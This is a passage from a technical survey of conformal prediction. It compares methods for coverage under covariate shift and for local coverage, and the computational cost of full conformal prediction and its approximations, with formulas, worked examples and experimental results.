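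The method returns the smallest θ for which the combined estimate reaches 1 − α. The theorem guarantees that, with high probability over the data, coverage is at least

1 − α − e₁e₂/q − (a term proportional to 1/(q√n)),

where e₁ is the root-mean-square error of the estimated odds, e₂ is the largest such error of m̂ over all thresholds, q is the share of new inputs in the pooled data, and n is the number of examples used to set the threshold. If e₁ and e₂ are both 0.1 and q is 0.5, the product term costs 2 points. The last term contains an unspecified constant, so the theorem shows that coverage approaches the target but gives no figure for a particular sample.

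Yang and colleagues recommend splitting the data into three parts, one to train the score, one to fit ŵ and m̂, and one to set the threshold. On the airfoil data with an artificial shift and a 90% target, this version of their doubly robust method had 90% coverage and an average width of 25.8 over 500 runs. Weighted conformal prediction with estimated weights had 99% coverage, but more than 90% of its intervals were infinite, and its average width was 47.7 even with widths capped at 50. The difference arises partly because the doubly robust method uses one threshold for every input, so it returns a finite interval even for inputs unlike the calibration data, where there is little evidence to support it.

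### A guarantee for most samples

Qiu and colleagues aim for the stronger PAC guarantee, under which miscoverage is at most α for most samples. Their method, PredSet-1Step, has four steps:

1. Divide the data into folds, and fit the classifier and the model of miscoverage on the examples outside each fold.
2. For each threshold on a grid, compute the doubly robust estimate of miscoverage on each fold and average the results.
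3. Add 1.64 standard errors to get an approximate 95% upper confidence bound.
4. Start from the widest sets and lower the threshold as long as the bound stays below α.

For the confidence bound to be valid, the product of the two estimation errors must shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the total number of examples. This holds if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). If one of the two models stays wrong even with unlimited data, the estimate of miscoverage still converges to the truth, but the confidence bound is generally invalid. Yang and colleagues' method needs only one good model, but its miscoverage may often exceed α by a small amount that shrinks with more data. Qiu and colleagues suggest that their own, slightly conservative version may be preferable for safety applications.

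Qiu and colleagues' bound on the error in the confidence level is of order n^(1/4) times the square root of the product of the two errors. If each of those two errors shrinks like n^(−1/3), the bound shrinks like n^(−1/12), so halving it takes about 4,000 times as much data. They acknowledge that the bound is probably loose, so their simulations are a better guide to practice.

In one simulation with 20 input variables and three possible labels, the target was at most 5% miscoverage with 95% confidence. PredSet-1Step came reasonably close to this with 2,000 or more examples, half of them unlabelled on average. Versions that used only the weights or only the model met the miscoverage limit in fewer than 90% of runs, even with 4,000 examples. Split conformal prediction that ignored the shift became less reliable as the sample grew, because its threshold converged to the one for the wrong population.

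They also predicted HIV infection in a South African cohort, using labelled data from urban and rural communities. To make the shift severe, they restricted the target population to people in peri-urban communities where fewer than 15% received antiretroviral treatment. They trained the score on 10,967 people and built the prediction sets from 1,418 people in each population, hiding the target group's outcomes until the evaluation. At a target coverage of 95%, PredSet-1Step covered 95.98% of the target group, compared with 91.89% for the method that ignored the shift.

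### Regularising towards a ratio that nobody estimates

The likelihood ratio and the score model are both hard to learn when inputs are high-dimensional, as images are. *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression* (Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) introduces LR-QR, which fits a threshold function h(x) by quantile regression without estimating the ratio separately. By the first-order condition behind conditional calibration, coverage is correct under a shift with ratio w if the fit can vary in the direction w. A class of functions large enough to include an unknown w may overfit, so LR-QR adds a penalty that pulls a multiple βh of the threshold function towards w.

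The natural penalty is the average of (βh(x) − w(x))² over the calibration distribution, which seems to require w. Expanding the square gives three terms:

E_cal[β²h(X)²] − 2E_cal[w(X)βh(X)] + E_cal[w(X)²].

The last term does not involve h or β, so it does not affect the minimum. In the middle term, weighting by the likelihood ratio turns an average over calibration inputs into an average over new inputs, so E_cal[w(X)βh(X)] = E_new[βh(X)]. In the clinic, with h = 1 for younger patients and 2 for older ones, the weighted calibration average is 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 × 2 = 1.6, and the plain average over new patients is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6. The unknown ratio has disappeared, and LR-QR minimises

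E_cal[pinball loss of h(X)] + λ · (E_cal[β²h(X)²] − 2E_new[βh(X)])

over h and β, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Sample averages replace the expectations. The pinball loss uses the labelled calibration data, the squared term uses a separate set of unlabelled inputs from the old population, and the last term uses unlabelled inputs from the new one.

With unlimited data, continuous scores and a linear class of functions that contains w, the minimum has zero slope in β and in the direction w. Combining the two conditions gives

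P_new(Y ∈ C(X)) = 1 − α + 2λβ · E_cal[(w(X) − βh(X))²].

The extra term is zero or more when β is positive, so coverage is at least the target. With λ = 0.02, β = 1 and a mean squared distance of 0.5, coverage exceeds the target by 2 percentage points.

For finite samples, Joshi and colleagues prove a lower bound on coverage that holds with high probability. The bound subtracts a sampling error and (1 − α) times the average distance between w and its closest approximation in the class. For fixed λ, the sampling error shrinks in proportion to the inverse fourth root of the sample sizes, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. The constants do not depend explicitly on the number of basis functions, but they do depend on how nearly redundant those functions are, and redundancy often increases as functions are added.

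The best λ is larger when a larger share of the data is unlabelled, because unlabelled inputs provide information about the shift, while labelled examples provide information about the score quantiles. At λ = 0 the method is ordinary quantile regression, which had too little coverage in the tests. Coverage improved as λ grew, then worsened when λ was too large. Joshi and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation on how close the slopes are to zero in held-out data, without using labels from the new population.

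One experiment used the Communities and Crime data, with 1,994 US communities and 127 input variables. The researchers trained a ridge regression on half of the communities. They split the other half at the median share of one racial group, calibrated on the communities at or below the median and tested on those above it. They did this for four racial groups, averaging each of the four shifts over 1,000 random splits. Split conformal prediction had too little coverage in two of the shifts and too much in the other two, while LR-QR stayed closer to the 90% target. No calibration community has a share above the median, so the true ratio is infinite there and the overlap condition fails. The theorem therefore does not apply, and the result shows only that the method extrapolated well on these data.

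The other experiment used the RxRx1 cell images. Unlike Gibbs and colleagues, Joshi and colleagues held out one of the 14 laboratory experiments at a time and calibrated on the other 13. Half of the images from the held-out experiment served as unlabelled data and the other half as the test set. The average distance from 90% coverage, over the 14 experiments and 50 random splits, was:

| Method | Average distance from the target (percentage points) |
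|---|---|
| LR-QR | 1.56 |
| Doubly robust calibration | 2.62 |
| Weighted conformal prediction with classifier weights | 4.03 |
| Distributionally robust optimisation, which widens sets to guard against a range of shifts | 5.25 |
| Split conformal prediction | 5.36 |

LR-QR's prediction sets were about as large as those of the other methods, so larger sets do not explain its advantage. In this test, the method still needed unlabelled images from the new experiment before it could correct the threshold for any prediction.

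### Matching averages, and refusing some inputs

Kernel mean matching chooses the calibration weights without a classifier. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) applies it to conformal prediction. The method minimizes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the weighted calibration inputs and the new inputs. The MMD is the largest difference between a function's weighted average over the calibration inputs and its average over the new inputs, among all functions in a kernel class with norm at most 1. Each weight must lie between 0 and a cap B, and the weights must average approximately 1. The threshold is the weighted quantile of the calibration scores.

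Matching these averages helps because coverage at a given threshold is itself the average of a function of the input, m(θ, x). If that function is in the kernel class or close to it, weights that match the averages of all such functions also give nearly the right coverage. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration answers, the theorem bounds the distance from the target coverage by

B_H · MMD + 2ε + (5 + √(½ log(1/δ))) / √ESS,

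where B_H limits the norm of the kernel functions that approximate m, ε is the approximation error, and ESS is the effective sample size. Closer matching reduces the first term but may need more uneven weights, which raises the last one. The bound is loose. At δ = 0.05 the last term alone is about 20 percentage points for an effective sample size of 1,000, and bringing it down to 5 points takes about 15,500. Coverage approaches the target only if the mismatch and the approximation error vanish while the effective sample size grows without limit.

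When some new inputs have no similar calibration examples, no bounded weights can match the averages. The selective version gives each new input a selection weight between 0 and 1 and optimises these together with the calibration weights. The average selection weight must be at least a chosen fraction. The method keeps the inputs with high selection weights, matches the averages again using only those inputs, and returns prediction sets only for them. In the experiments the fraction was one half, so half of the new inputs received no prediction set. The coverage result applies only to the retained inputs. In drug screening or medicine, the rejected cases could go to a laboratory test or a clinician.

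Laghuvarapu and colleagues tested the method on five collections of molecules. The test set was the 15% of molecules in each collection furthest from its centre in a standard representation of chemical structure. They averaged the absolute difference between actual and target coverage over nine targets from 50% to 90%. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Property to predict | Split conformal | Classifier weights | Kernel mean matching | Selective version |
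|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity (AMES) | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Toxicity (Tox21) | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Crossing the blood–brain barrier | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| Heart toxicity (hERG) | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Blocking HIV replication | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

Classifier weights made coverage worse on the HIV data than no correction. The selective version reduced the average error by 55% compared with CoDrug, an earlier method that estimates densities from eight learned features. Without selection, the reduction was about 19%, so much of the gain comes from dropping the half of the molecules that are hardest to match. Even with selection, coverage was 21 points off on the blood–brain barrier data.

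### What each method needs

The table compares the guarantees for average coverage in the new population.

| Method | Labelled data | Unlabelled data | High-dimensional inputs | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal, known ratio | One calibration set | None | Uneven weights leave little information | Exact, at any sample size |
| Weighted conformal, classifier weights | One calibration set | New inputs | The classifier must learn the whole ratio | Approximate, with a loss up to the error in the ratio |
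| Doubly robust calibration | Three parts recommended | New inputs | One of two models must be good | Asymptotic |
| PredSet-1Step | Separate score-training data, then folds that share the rest | New inputs | Both models must be fairly good | Asymptotic, for most samples |
| LR-QR | One calibration set | New inputs and extra old inputs | The function class must come close to the ratio | Approximate, with an error that shrinks with data if the class contains the ratio |
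| KMM-CP | One calibration set | New inputs | Depends on the learned features and the kernel | Asymptotic; the selective version covers only retained inputs |

All of these guarantees hold on average over the new population, or over the retained part of it, not for each input. LR-QR's threshold varies with the input, but its theorem still concerns average coverage under one shift.

Coverage at single inputs can be good in practice if the score adapts to them. Yang and colleagues ran a simulation with four Gaussian input variables and a score based on estimated quantiles. Doubly robust calibration and weighted conformal prediction both reached the target coverage at inputs within a distance of 2 from the centre, a region that holds about 59% of inputs. They did so because of the score and the simple linear data, and neither method guarantees coverage at single inputs. Joshi and colleagues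 leave open whether their approach could guarantee coverage within groups of the new population without estimating the full ratio.

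## Coverage in the neighbourhood of the test input

Conditional calibration requires the user to choose a class of shifts in advance. Another way to approximate coverage at single inputs is to rely on calibration examples that resemble the test input. A method can use these examples to adjust the score for local noise, or give them more weight when setting the threshold.

### Scores that adapt under one threshold

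The locally scaled residual, |y − f(x)|/ρ(x), is a score that adjusts for local noise by dividing by ρ(x), an estimate of the typical size of the error at x. A threshold of 2 gives the interval f(x) ± 2ρ(x), which is ±8 mmHg for a patient with a typical error of 4 mmHg and ±16 mmHg for one with a typical error of 8 mmHg. Conformalized quantile regression also adjusts for local noise, but it uses estimated quantiles of y.

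Marginal coverage holds with any score, but coverage at single inputs depends on how accurate the estimates are. Suppose the clinic's errors are Gaussian, and ρ is right for younger patients but 20% too low for older ones. A threshold with 90% average coverage then covers about 92% of younger patients and 83% of older ones. Both figures are closer to the target than the 95% and 70% without scaling, but coverage for older patients is still too low.

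Guan (2021), in *Localized Conformal Prediction*, gives an example where the quantile estimates are bound to be poor. Inputs are spread evenly from −5 to 5. The standard deviation of the noise falls to 0.16 as the input approaches −4.5 or 4.5, then jumps to 2. A neural network trained on 2,000 examples could not follow the quantiles near the ends of this range, so the scores there remained uneven and no single threshold suited every input.

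Dividing residuals by an estimate of their local scale can also produce extremely wide intervals. On two Facebook post datasets with a 95% target, locally scaled residuals gave an average width above 100, compared with about 1.1 for constant-width intervals and 0.92 for conformalized quantile regression. The locally scaled average fell below 1 when Guan left out a small share of unusual posts. Hore and Barber (2023) point out in *Conformal prediction with local weights* that split conformal prediction has no distribution-free local guarantee, whatever score it uses.

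### A neighbourhood as a covariate shift

The alternative is to let the threshold vary with the input. Tibshirani and colleagues observed that coverage near a chosen input x₀ is a covariate shift problem with a known likelihood ratio. Let K be a kernel, a function that is large near x₀ and falls with distance at a rate set by a bandwidth h. Drawing new patients mostly from ages around x₀ = 62 is a shift whose likelihood ratio is proportional to K. Weighted conformal prediction with weights from K therefore covers at least 90% of these patients on average. The guarantee holds only for the x₀ the user fixed beforehand. Patients around 45 need new weights and a new band, and Tibshirani and colleagues had no method for a single band with this property at every x₀.

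Coverage can fail even on average if the weights are centred on each new input. The threshold covers a random neighbour of the new patient 90% of the time, but the patient may differ from the neighbours. In an example by Guan, 47% of inputs lie at a central point, where the answer is always 0. Another 5.3% lie at each of ten outer points, where answers are spread evenly between −1 and 1. If the neighbourhood of an outer point contains only that point and the centre, 90% of the neighbours have a score of 0, so the local threshold shrinks to 0 as the data grow. The intervals then miss nearly every answer at the outer points, and average coverage is 47% instead of 90%.

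*Conformal prediction with localization* (Guan, 2019) introduced localized conformal prediction, which restores average coverage by changing the level of the local quantile for each candidate answer.

1. Add the candidate's score to the n calibration scores.
2. Around each of the n + 1 examples, compute the weighted quantile of the scores at some level a.
3. Find the smallest a for which at least 90% of the n + 1 examples have scores no larger than their own local quantile.
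4. Keep the candidate if its score is no larger than its own local quantile at that level.

The procedure treats all n + 1 examples alike, so average coverage is at least 90% for any distribution. Hore and Barber show that it is full conformal prediction with a new score, the weighted share of nearby examples with smaller errors. An error of 9 mmHg therefore scores high among patients whose errors are usually 3 and low among patients whose errors are usually 12. Guan proves local coverage only under extra assumptions such as smoothness, and no distribution-free local guarantee is known for this method.

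### A random centre

Hore and Barber obtain such a guarantee by moving the centre of the weights at random. Their method, randomly localized conformal prediction, draws a random point x̃ near the new input x, using the kernel as the probability density. It then runs weighted conformal prediction with weights K(Xᵢ, x̃) for the calibration examples and K(x, x̃) for the new input.

Suppose the kernel is a box that reaches 5 years in either direction, and the random centre is 62. Given only the centre, the patient is a random draw from people aged 57 to 67, with each age as likely as its share of the calibration data in that range. This is a covariate shift with known weights, so weighted conformal prediction gives at least 90% coverage for each value of the centre. Averaging over centres then gives marginal coverage. The argument does not apply when the centre is the patient's own age, because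 the centre then reveals that age exactly.

Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, describe conformal methods in general as revealing part of the information about the data and relying on a distribution for the data given that part. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) builds on the random centre to combine data from several sources.

The local guarantee covers any set B of inputs. For a box kernel with bandwidth h it is

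P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ B) ≥ 1 − α − (share of B that lies within 2h of its boundary).

Patients near the boundary of B weaken the guarantee because some of their neighbours lie outside B, and the bound allows for the possibility that the method misses all of these patients. If B is the patients aged 50 to 70, with ages spread evenly, then with a bandwidth of half a year, 10% of them are within a year of the boundary, so the guarantee is 80%. With a bandwidth of 0.1 years the guarantee is 88%, but the window is only 0.2 years wide. If a clinic has 10,000 calibration patients spread evenly between ages 20 and 80, about 33 fall in that window.

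With d input variables and a ball of radius r, the loss for evenly spread inputs is 1 − (1 − 2h/r)^d. When h/r is 0.05, the loss is 10 percentage points in one dimension and 41 in five.

Hore and Barber also bound the coverage loss under covariate shifts that the user has not specified. If the likelihood ratio's slope is never steeper than L, a box kernel with bandwidth h loses at most h · L of coverage. For example, if the ratio rises steadily from 0.5 at age 20 to 1.5 at age 80, its slope is 1/60 per year, so with a bandwidth of 3 years the loss is at most 5 percentage points. Gibbs and colleagues' bound for functions with a limited slope has the same form, with their penalty λ in place of h. The boundary formula covers abrupt shifts, such as a hospital no longer admitting patients under 40.

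Because the centre is random, the same patient and the same data can give different intervals on different runs. In Hore and Barber's simulations, the width varied by up to 20–25% of the average. They tried to remove the randomness by drawing many centres and averaging the resulting p-values (each the weighted share of calibration scores at least as large as the candidate's). Averaging lowers the guaranteed coverage to 1 − 2α, or 80% for a 90% target, though in practice the intervals could cover far more often than the target. They leave open how to average without these problems.

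### How many examples a neighbourhood contains

A narrow bandwidth makes the neighbours more similar to the new input but leaves fewer of them. For example, if 10,000 calibration inputs are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, a neighbourhood that is a smaller cube with sides of length 0.1 contains only about 10 of them.

| Input variables | Share of the volume | Expected calibration examples |
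|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/10 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1/1,000 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.000001 |

With 1,000 neighbours, the coverage of a 90% threshold varies by about 1 percentage point between calibration samples. With 10 neighbours, the threshold is the largest of their scores, and coverage varies by about 8 points. With none, the prediction set contains every answer. The cube would need sides of length 0.79 to keep 1,000 neighbours in ten dimensions. That is most of the range of every variable, so the method would hardly be local.

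Guan measured the trade-off with one Gaussian input variable, 1,000 calibration examples and a 95% target. In a setting where the noise grew with the input's distance from zero, the narrowest bandwidth gave infinite intervals for 29% of inputs and an average width of 1.88 for the rest. The widest bandwidth, which barely localizes, gave an average width of 4.19. A bandwidth chosen automatically from the training data gave infinite intervals for 1% of inputs and an average width of 3.15 for the rest, while split conformal prediction had a width of 4.26. Guan considers an infinite interval a possible advantage because it shows the user that the calibration data represent the input poorly.

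Hore and Barber tested up to 50 Gaussian input variables with 2,000 calibration examples. They compared coverage in the half of inputs closest to the mean with coverage in the outer half. With bandwidths chosen to keep the effective sample size at 50, coverage in the two halves was about 1 percentage point from the 90% target with random centres and about 3 points with Guan's method, except in the lowest dimensions. This is a coarse test of local coverage because each group contains half the population.

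With a fixed bandwidth of 1.5, the random centre again gave nearly equal coverage and Guan's method gave very uneven coverage. A rough calculation suggests that this result means little at 50 variables, because the new input would usually carry more than 10% of the weight, which makes an ordinary prediction set infinite.

### Similar errors instead of similar inputs

Measuring similarity by the distance between inputs wastes data if most variables are unrelated to the noise. In *Posterior Conformal Prediction*, Zhang and Candès (2024) therefore treat two inputs as similar if the model's errors have similar distributions at both. They model the errors at each input as a mixture of a few clusters, such as "small errors" and "large errors", and estimate the probability that an input belongs to each cluster. Two patients with different ages and weights count as similar if both have a 70% chance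 of belonging to the large-error cluster.

The method also needs randomness, because the exact probabilities could identify the new patient. It draws m cluster labels at random from the new patient's probabilities and weights each calibration patient by the probability of drawing the same labels from that patient's probabilities. Suppose m = 10 and the draw gives 7 labels for large errors and 3 for small ones. A calibration patient with a 70% chance of large errors gets a weight proportional to 0.7⁷ × 0.3³. Relative to that weight, a patient with a 50% chance gets 0.44 and one with a 20% chance gets 0.003.

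Coverage is at least 1 − α given the drawn label frequencies, even if the mixture model is wrong, provided the estimation treats the new example like the others. As in full conformal prediction, this means including each candidate answer when estimating the clusters. Coverage at single inputs does depend on the mixture model. If the model holds, and the method uses a large-m approximation to the weights with fixed cluster probabilities, then miscoverage given the inputs is at most

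α + 2 · (weighted average of the differences in true cluster probabilities between the calibration examples and the new input),

where the difference for one example is the sum over clusters. If the heavily weighted examples differ from the new patient by 0.02 in each of two probabilities, the bound allows 8 extra points of miscoverage.

In a simulation with six input variables, the noise depended on only one. With 5,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, the coverage of posterior conformal prediction stayed close to 90% over the whole range of that variable. The randomly localized intervals, which depend on distance in all six variables, lost coverage in places and fluctuated irregularly.

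Zhang and Candès also predicted crime rates from 99 features of US communities. They measured the worst coverage over slices of the data, each containing all communities for which some weighted sum of the features lies in a given range. The worst coverage was about 80% for split conformal prediction and close to 90% for random localization, conditional calibration and posterior conformal prediction. Of these three, only posterior conformal prediction gave intervals about as short as split conformal prediction did. Its advantage was smaller on data about the popularity of online news, where conditional calibration gave shorter intervals with slightly lower worst-slice coverage.

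Zhang and Candès expect their method to perform worse if the model's accuracy varies in many ways across inputs. Describing the errors then takes many clusters or a large m, either of which concentrates the weight on few examples and widens the intervals.

They also found that, in a survey of medical spending and use, calibrating separately for women lowered coverage for women whose other characteristics were more typical of men, compared with a single calibration for everyone. People with those characteristics make up a smaller share of women than of the whole population, so they have less influence on the women's threshold. Applying the weights within each group was meant to restore coverage for these women.

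### Three sources of error

Min, Peng and Zou, in *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications*, bound the distance between coverage at a given input and the target by the sum of three errors:

- **Score-estimation error** is the difference between the score the method has learned and the one it would learn from unlimited data.
- **Finite-sample calibration error** comes from setting the threshold with a limited number of scores, and grows when the weights are uneven.
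- **Conditional-mismatch error** is the difference between the right threshold for this input and the one the method would use with unlimited calibration data. More calibration examples do not reduce it unless the method also changes, for instance by narrowing the bandwidth.

The table shows how the errors scale with the calibration sample size n, the number of input variables d and the bandwidth h, leaving out constants and logarithms.

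| Method | Score estimation | Calibration | Conditional mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformalized quantile regression | Error of the estimated quantiles | 1/√n | 0 |
| Guan's localized method | 1/√(nh^d) + h | 1/√n | 0 |
| Randomly localized method | 0 | 1/√(nh^d) | h |
| Conditional calibration, d₀ basis functions | (d₀/n)^(1/3) | 1/√n | Depends on how well the class fits the true quantiles |

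The mismatch is zero for Guan's method because its score is a local rank. With unlimited data, such ranks have the same distribution at every input, so one threshold is right everywhere. The two localized methods have the same total, 1/√(nh^d) + h. The best bandwidth balances the two terms, and the total then shrinks like n^(−1/(d+2)). Halving the total takes 8 times as much data with one input variable, 32 times with three and about 4,000 times with ten.

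The same theory shows how to combine localization with a known covariate shift. The normalised weight is the weight divided by its average over the calibration distribution. Without a shift, marginal coverage holds if the normalised weight, averaged over the random centre, equals 1 at every input. Random localization meets this condition, but weights centred on the new input generally do not. After a shift, the average must instead equal the likelihood ratio w(x), which the weight w(x) · K(x, x̃) achieves. If the score already removes the differences in noise between inputs, w(x) alone is enough.

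The researchers compared 11 procedures in simulations with 5 to 20 Gaussian input variables. Ten of them came from running five input-adaptive methods with and without likelihood-ratio weights. The eleventh was weighted conformal prediction with the plain absolute error. The researchers did not test random localization with the combined weight.

The figures below are for ten variables, 500 calibration examples, a 90% target and test inputs whose standard deviation is 20% larger than in the calibration data. Average coverage was between 81% and 90% without likelihood-ratio weights and between 89% and 91% with them. For the weighted procedures, the table gives the average distance, in percentage points, between coverage at single test inputs and the target.

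| How the noise varies | No adaptation | Guan's localized method | Estimated score distribution | Linear quantile regression | Quantile random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregularly | 10.7 | 10.6 | 10.2 | 10.5 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| Steeply | 7.0 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| Mildly | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Localizing by distance improved on no adaptation by at most 0.6 points, as one would expect with 500 examples in ten dimensions. Scores based on flexible quantile estimates did better, but when the noise varied irregularly, no procedure came closer than 9 points to 90% coverage. These figures also understate the error for any one user, because the researchers averaged coverage at each input over 50 repetitions before comparing it with 90%.

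### What a limit guarantees for a fixed sample

A method is asymptotically conditionally valid if its coverage at each input approaches 1 − α as the sample size n grows. Like Lei and Wasserman's shrinking bins, the localized methods achieve this under smoothness conditions, if the bandwidth h shrinks to zero while the number of neighbours, nh^d, grows to infinity.

The result does not give a coverage figure for a sample of 10,000, because the constants in the bounds depend on the unknown distribution and can differ from one input to another. With ten variables, h must also be well above n^(−1/10), or 0.4 for 10,000 examples, for a neighbourhood to contain many of them. If each variable has a range of length 1, such a neighbourhood covers a large part of every range. Most users with ten or more relevant variables will therefore not have enough data to get close to the limit.

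Measuring local coverage on extra labelled data is also difficult because few examples fall near the test input. In the three-dimensional example, only about ten of 10,000 test examples would fall in the small cube. If the true coverage there were only 70%, the prediction sets would still contain at least nine of the ten true labels about 15% of the time.

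## What each guarantee costs to compute

Split conformal prediction does almost all of its computation once, when the user trains the model, computes the n calibration scores and sorts them. Each new prediction then needs one run of the model and the stored threshold. Calibrating non-overlapping groups separately takes one sorted list per group. Weighted conformal prediction has a different threshold for each input, but if the user stores the running total of the weights next to the sorted scores, finding a threshold among 100,000 calibration examples takes about 17 comparisons. Other methods take more computation because they repeat some fitting for every prediction.

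### Refitting the model for every candidate answer

Full conformal prediction uses every labelled example for both training and calibration. To test a candidate answer y for a new input x, it adds the pair (x, y) to the n examples, refits the model on all n + 1, and uses that fit to score each one. The prediction set includes y if its score does not rank too high among the n + 1 scores. With 100 candidates for each of 1,000 patients, this takes 100,000 fits, or 69 days at one minute per fit.

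This computation can make the sets narrower, because the model trains on all the data, but the guarantee is still only marginal. For the user's particular training sample, the guarantee can be worse than with split conformal prediction. Amann (2025), in *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets*, cites an example by Bian and Barber in which full conformal prediction has coverage close to zero for a share α of training samples. Amann proves that if the score is stable, meaning that removing one training example barely changes it, and the sets are slightly enlarged, then coverage in large samples rarely falls noticeably below the target.

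For a few models, the user can compute the prediction set from a formula instead of refitting. In ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients), every prediction is a linear function of the responses in the data. Each residual is then a linear function of the candidate y, so the user can solve directly for the values of y that belong in the set. Razafindrakoto, Celisse and Lacaille (2026), in *Approximate full-conformal prediction in an RKHS*, note that similar methods exist for other penalised linear regressions but not for models in general.

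The common shortcut is to refit the model only for candidate answers on a grid and round every other candidate to the nearest grid value. Bhattacharyya, Zhang and Barber (2026) point out in *Approximating full conformal prediction* that this has no general coverage guarantee. The method rounds the new answer but not the training answers, so the fit no longer treats the n + 1 examples alike, and the ranking argument fails. One-step updates, which train on the n examples and then add the new one with a single gradient step, have the same problem.

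The tournament correction compares the new example with one training example at a time and applies the same approximation to both. A candidate label enters the prediction set if the new example has the higher score in fewer than (1 − α)(n + 1) of the n comparisons. With 99 training examples and α = 0.1, that means fewer than 90 of 99. Coverage is at least 1 − 2α for any distribution, so a user who asks for 90% is guaranteed 80%. With a stable model and slightly wider sets, the guarantee comes close to 1 − α.

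The simplest form of the correction leaves both examples out of the training data. It takes n fits in total, which can be reused for every new input. Applied to a grid, the correction needs a separate fit for each combination of training example and grid value, and these fits must be repeated for every new input. With 1,000 training examples and 100 grid values, that is 100,000 fits per prediction, compared with 100 for the uncorrected grid method.

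The jackknife+ is a related method that returns an interval directly. For each training example, the user fits the model without it, records the error on that example, and predicts the answer for the new input. The interval runs from the α quantile of prediction minus error to the 1 − α quantile of prediction plus error. Jackknife-minmax uses the most extreme of the n predictions, which gives wider intervals and a stronger guarantee. Cross-conformal prediction leaves out larger blocks of data, so it needs fewer fits.

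| Method | Model fits | Guaranteed average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 1 in total | 1 − α |
| Full conformal on a grid of M answers | M for each new input | None in general |
| Cross-conformal with V blocks, V < n | V in total | 1 − 2α − √(2/n) |
| Jackknife+ | n in total | 1 − 2α |
| Jackknife-minmax | n in total | 1 − α |

*Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out* (Cong and Liu, 2026) reduces the n fits of both jackknife methods to one. The method fits the model to all the data, then estimates the effect of removing each example by taking one Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss at the full fit. The guarantees in the table then hold only in the limit, as the numbers of examples and variables grow in proportion. The proof also assumes Gaussian inputs and a smooth, penalised, convex loss. In simulations with 100 training examples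 and 50 to 200 variables, the fast versions had about the same coverage and interval length as the exact ones and took much less time. Cong and Liu also show that, in one high-dimensional linear model, full conformal, split conformal and the two jackknife methods all give the same intervals in the limit, even though split conformal fits the model only once.

Two approximations stay closer to the full conformal set. Amann's formula avoids recomputing the quantile for every candidate. For a common type of score, a bisection finds the end of the interval to within ε in about log₂(1/ε) steps, and for some scores the formula needs no refits. The formula's coverage matches that of full conformal prediction in the limit if the score is stable. For kernel regression with smooth losses, Razafindrakoto and colleagues use a single fit to bound how far each score could move as the candidate answer changes,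 and build a region that always contains the full conformal one. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α for any sample size. They also bound how much larger the region can be.

In classification, full conformal prediction trains the model once for each candidate label, so 1,000 labels require 1,000 trainings per image. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) reduces this number by first removing implausible labels with split conformal prediction at miscoverage rate α₁, using a model that needs no training on the task. Full conformal prediction then tests only the remaining labels at rate α₂, and the final set misses the true label with probability at most α₁ + α₂. If 10 of 1,000 labels remain after the first step, each image needs 10 trainings instead of 1,000. For a fixed α₁ + α₂, a larger α₁ leaves fewer labels to test but requires a smaller α₂.

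Another approach is in-context learning, in which a trained model reads the labelled examples as part of its input. Trying a different candidate answer changes only this input, so the model needs no retraining. *From predictions to confidence intervals* (2025) applies this to numerical answers and *Optimizing In-Context Learning for Efficient Full Conformal Prediction* (2025) to classification. The coverage proof requires that the order of the examples not affect the result.

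*Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (Ashouritaklimi, Cortinovis and Caron, 2026) keeps the trained model fixed and puts a simple Bayesian model on its residuals. Earlier Bayesian scores often required averaging over many sampled parameter values, but this one has a closed formula. A root-finding search replaces the grid of candidates. Like the other methods discussed so far, it guarantees only marginal coverage.

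### Finding the largest acceptable score

Conditional calibration, which guarantees coverage under a whole class of covariate shifts, is a form of full conformal prediction that refits only the threshold function. The trained model stays fixed, so this step takes no more computation for a large neural network than for a small one. But the method as defined still requires a new quantile regression for every candidate score of every new input. Gibbs and colleagues avoid most of these fits by solving the dual form of the regression problem.

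The dual has one variable η for each of the n + 1 examples. It measures how fast the minimum total loss rises as that example's score rises:

- η = −α if the score is below its threshold;
- η = 1 − α if the score is above its threshold;
- η lies between these two values if the score is exactly on the threshold.

A candidate answer therefore belongs in the set if the new example's η is below 1 − α. This test also gives a definite answer when several thresholds minimise the loss equally well.

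The new example's η never decreases as its guessed score S rises. The dual maximises a sum that is linear in S, so its maximum is a convex function of S, and η is the slope of that function. The acceptable values of S are therefore those below a single cut-off, which binary search can find. If the cut-off lies between 0 and 100 mmHg, ten fits locate it to within 0.1 mmHg, whereas a grid that fine would need 1,000.

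In an example with a constant threshold, the calibration scores are 2, 4, 6 and 8 and the target coverage is 70%, so α = 0.3. The threshold is the fourth smallest of the five scores, including the test score, and the five values of η must add up to zero.

| Guessed score S | Threshold | η of the new example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | 6 | −0.3 |
| Between 6 and 8 | S itself | 0.2 |
| Above 8 | 8 | 0.7 |

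The largest acceptable score is 8, as in split conformal prediction. The new score is equally likely to have any of the five ranks, so coverage is 4/5, or 80%, which is 10 percentage points above the target.

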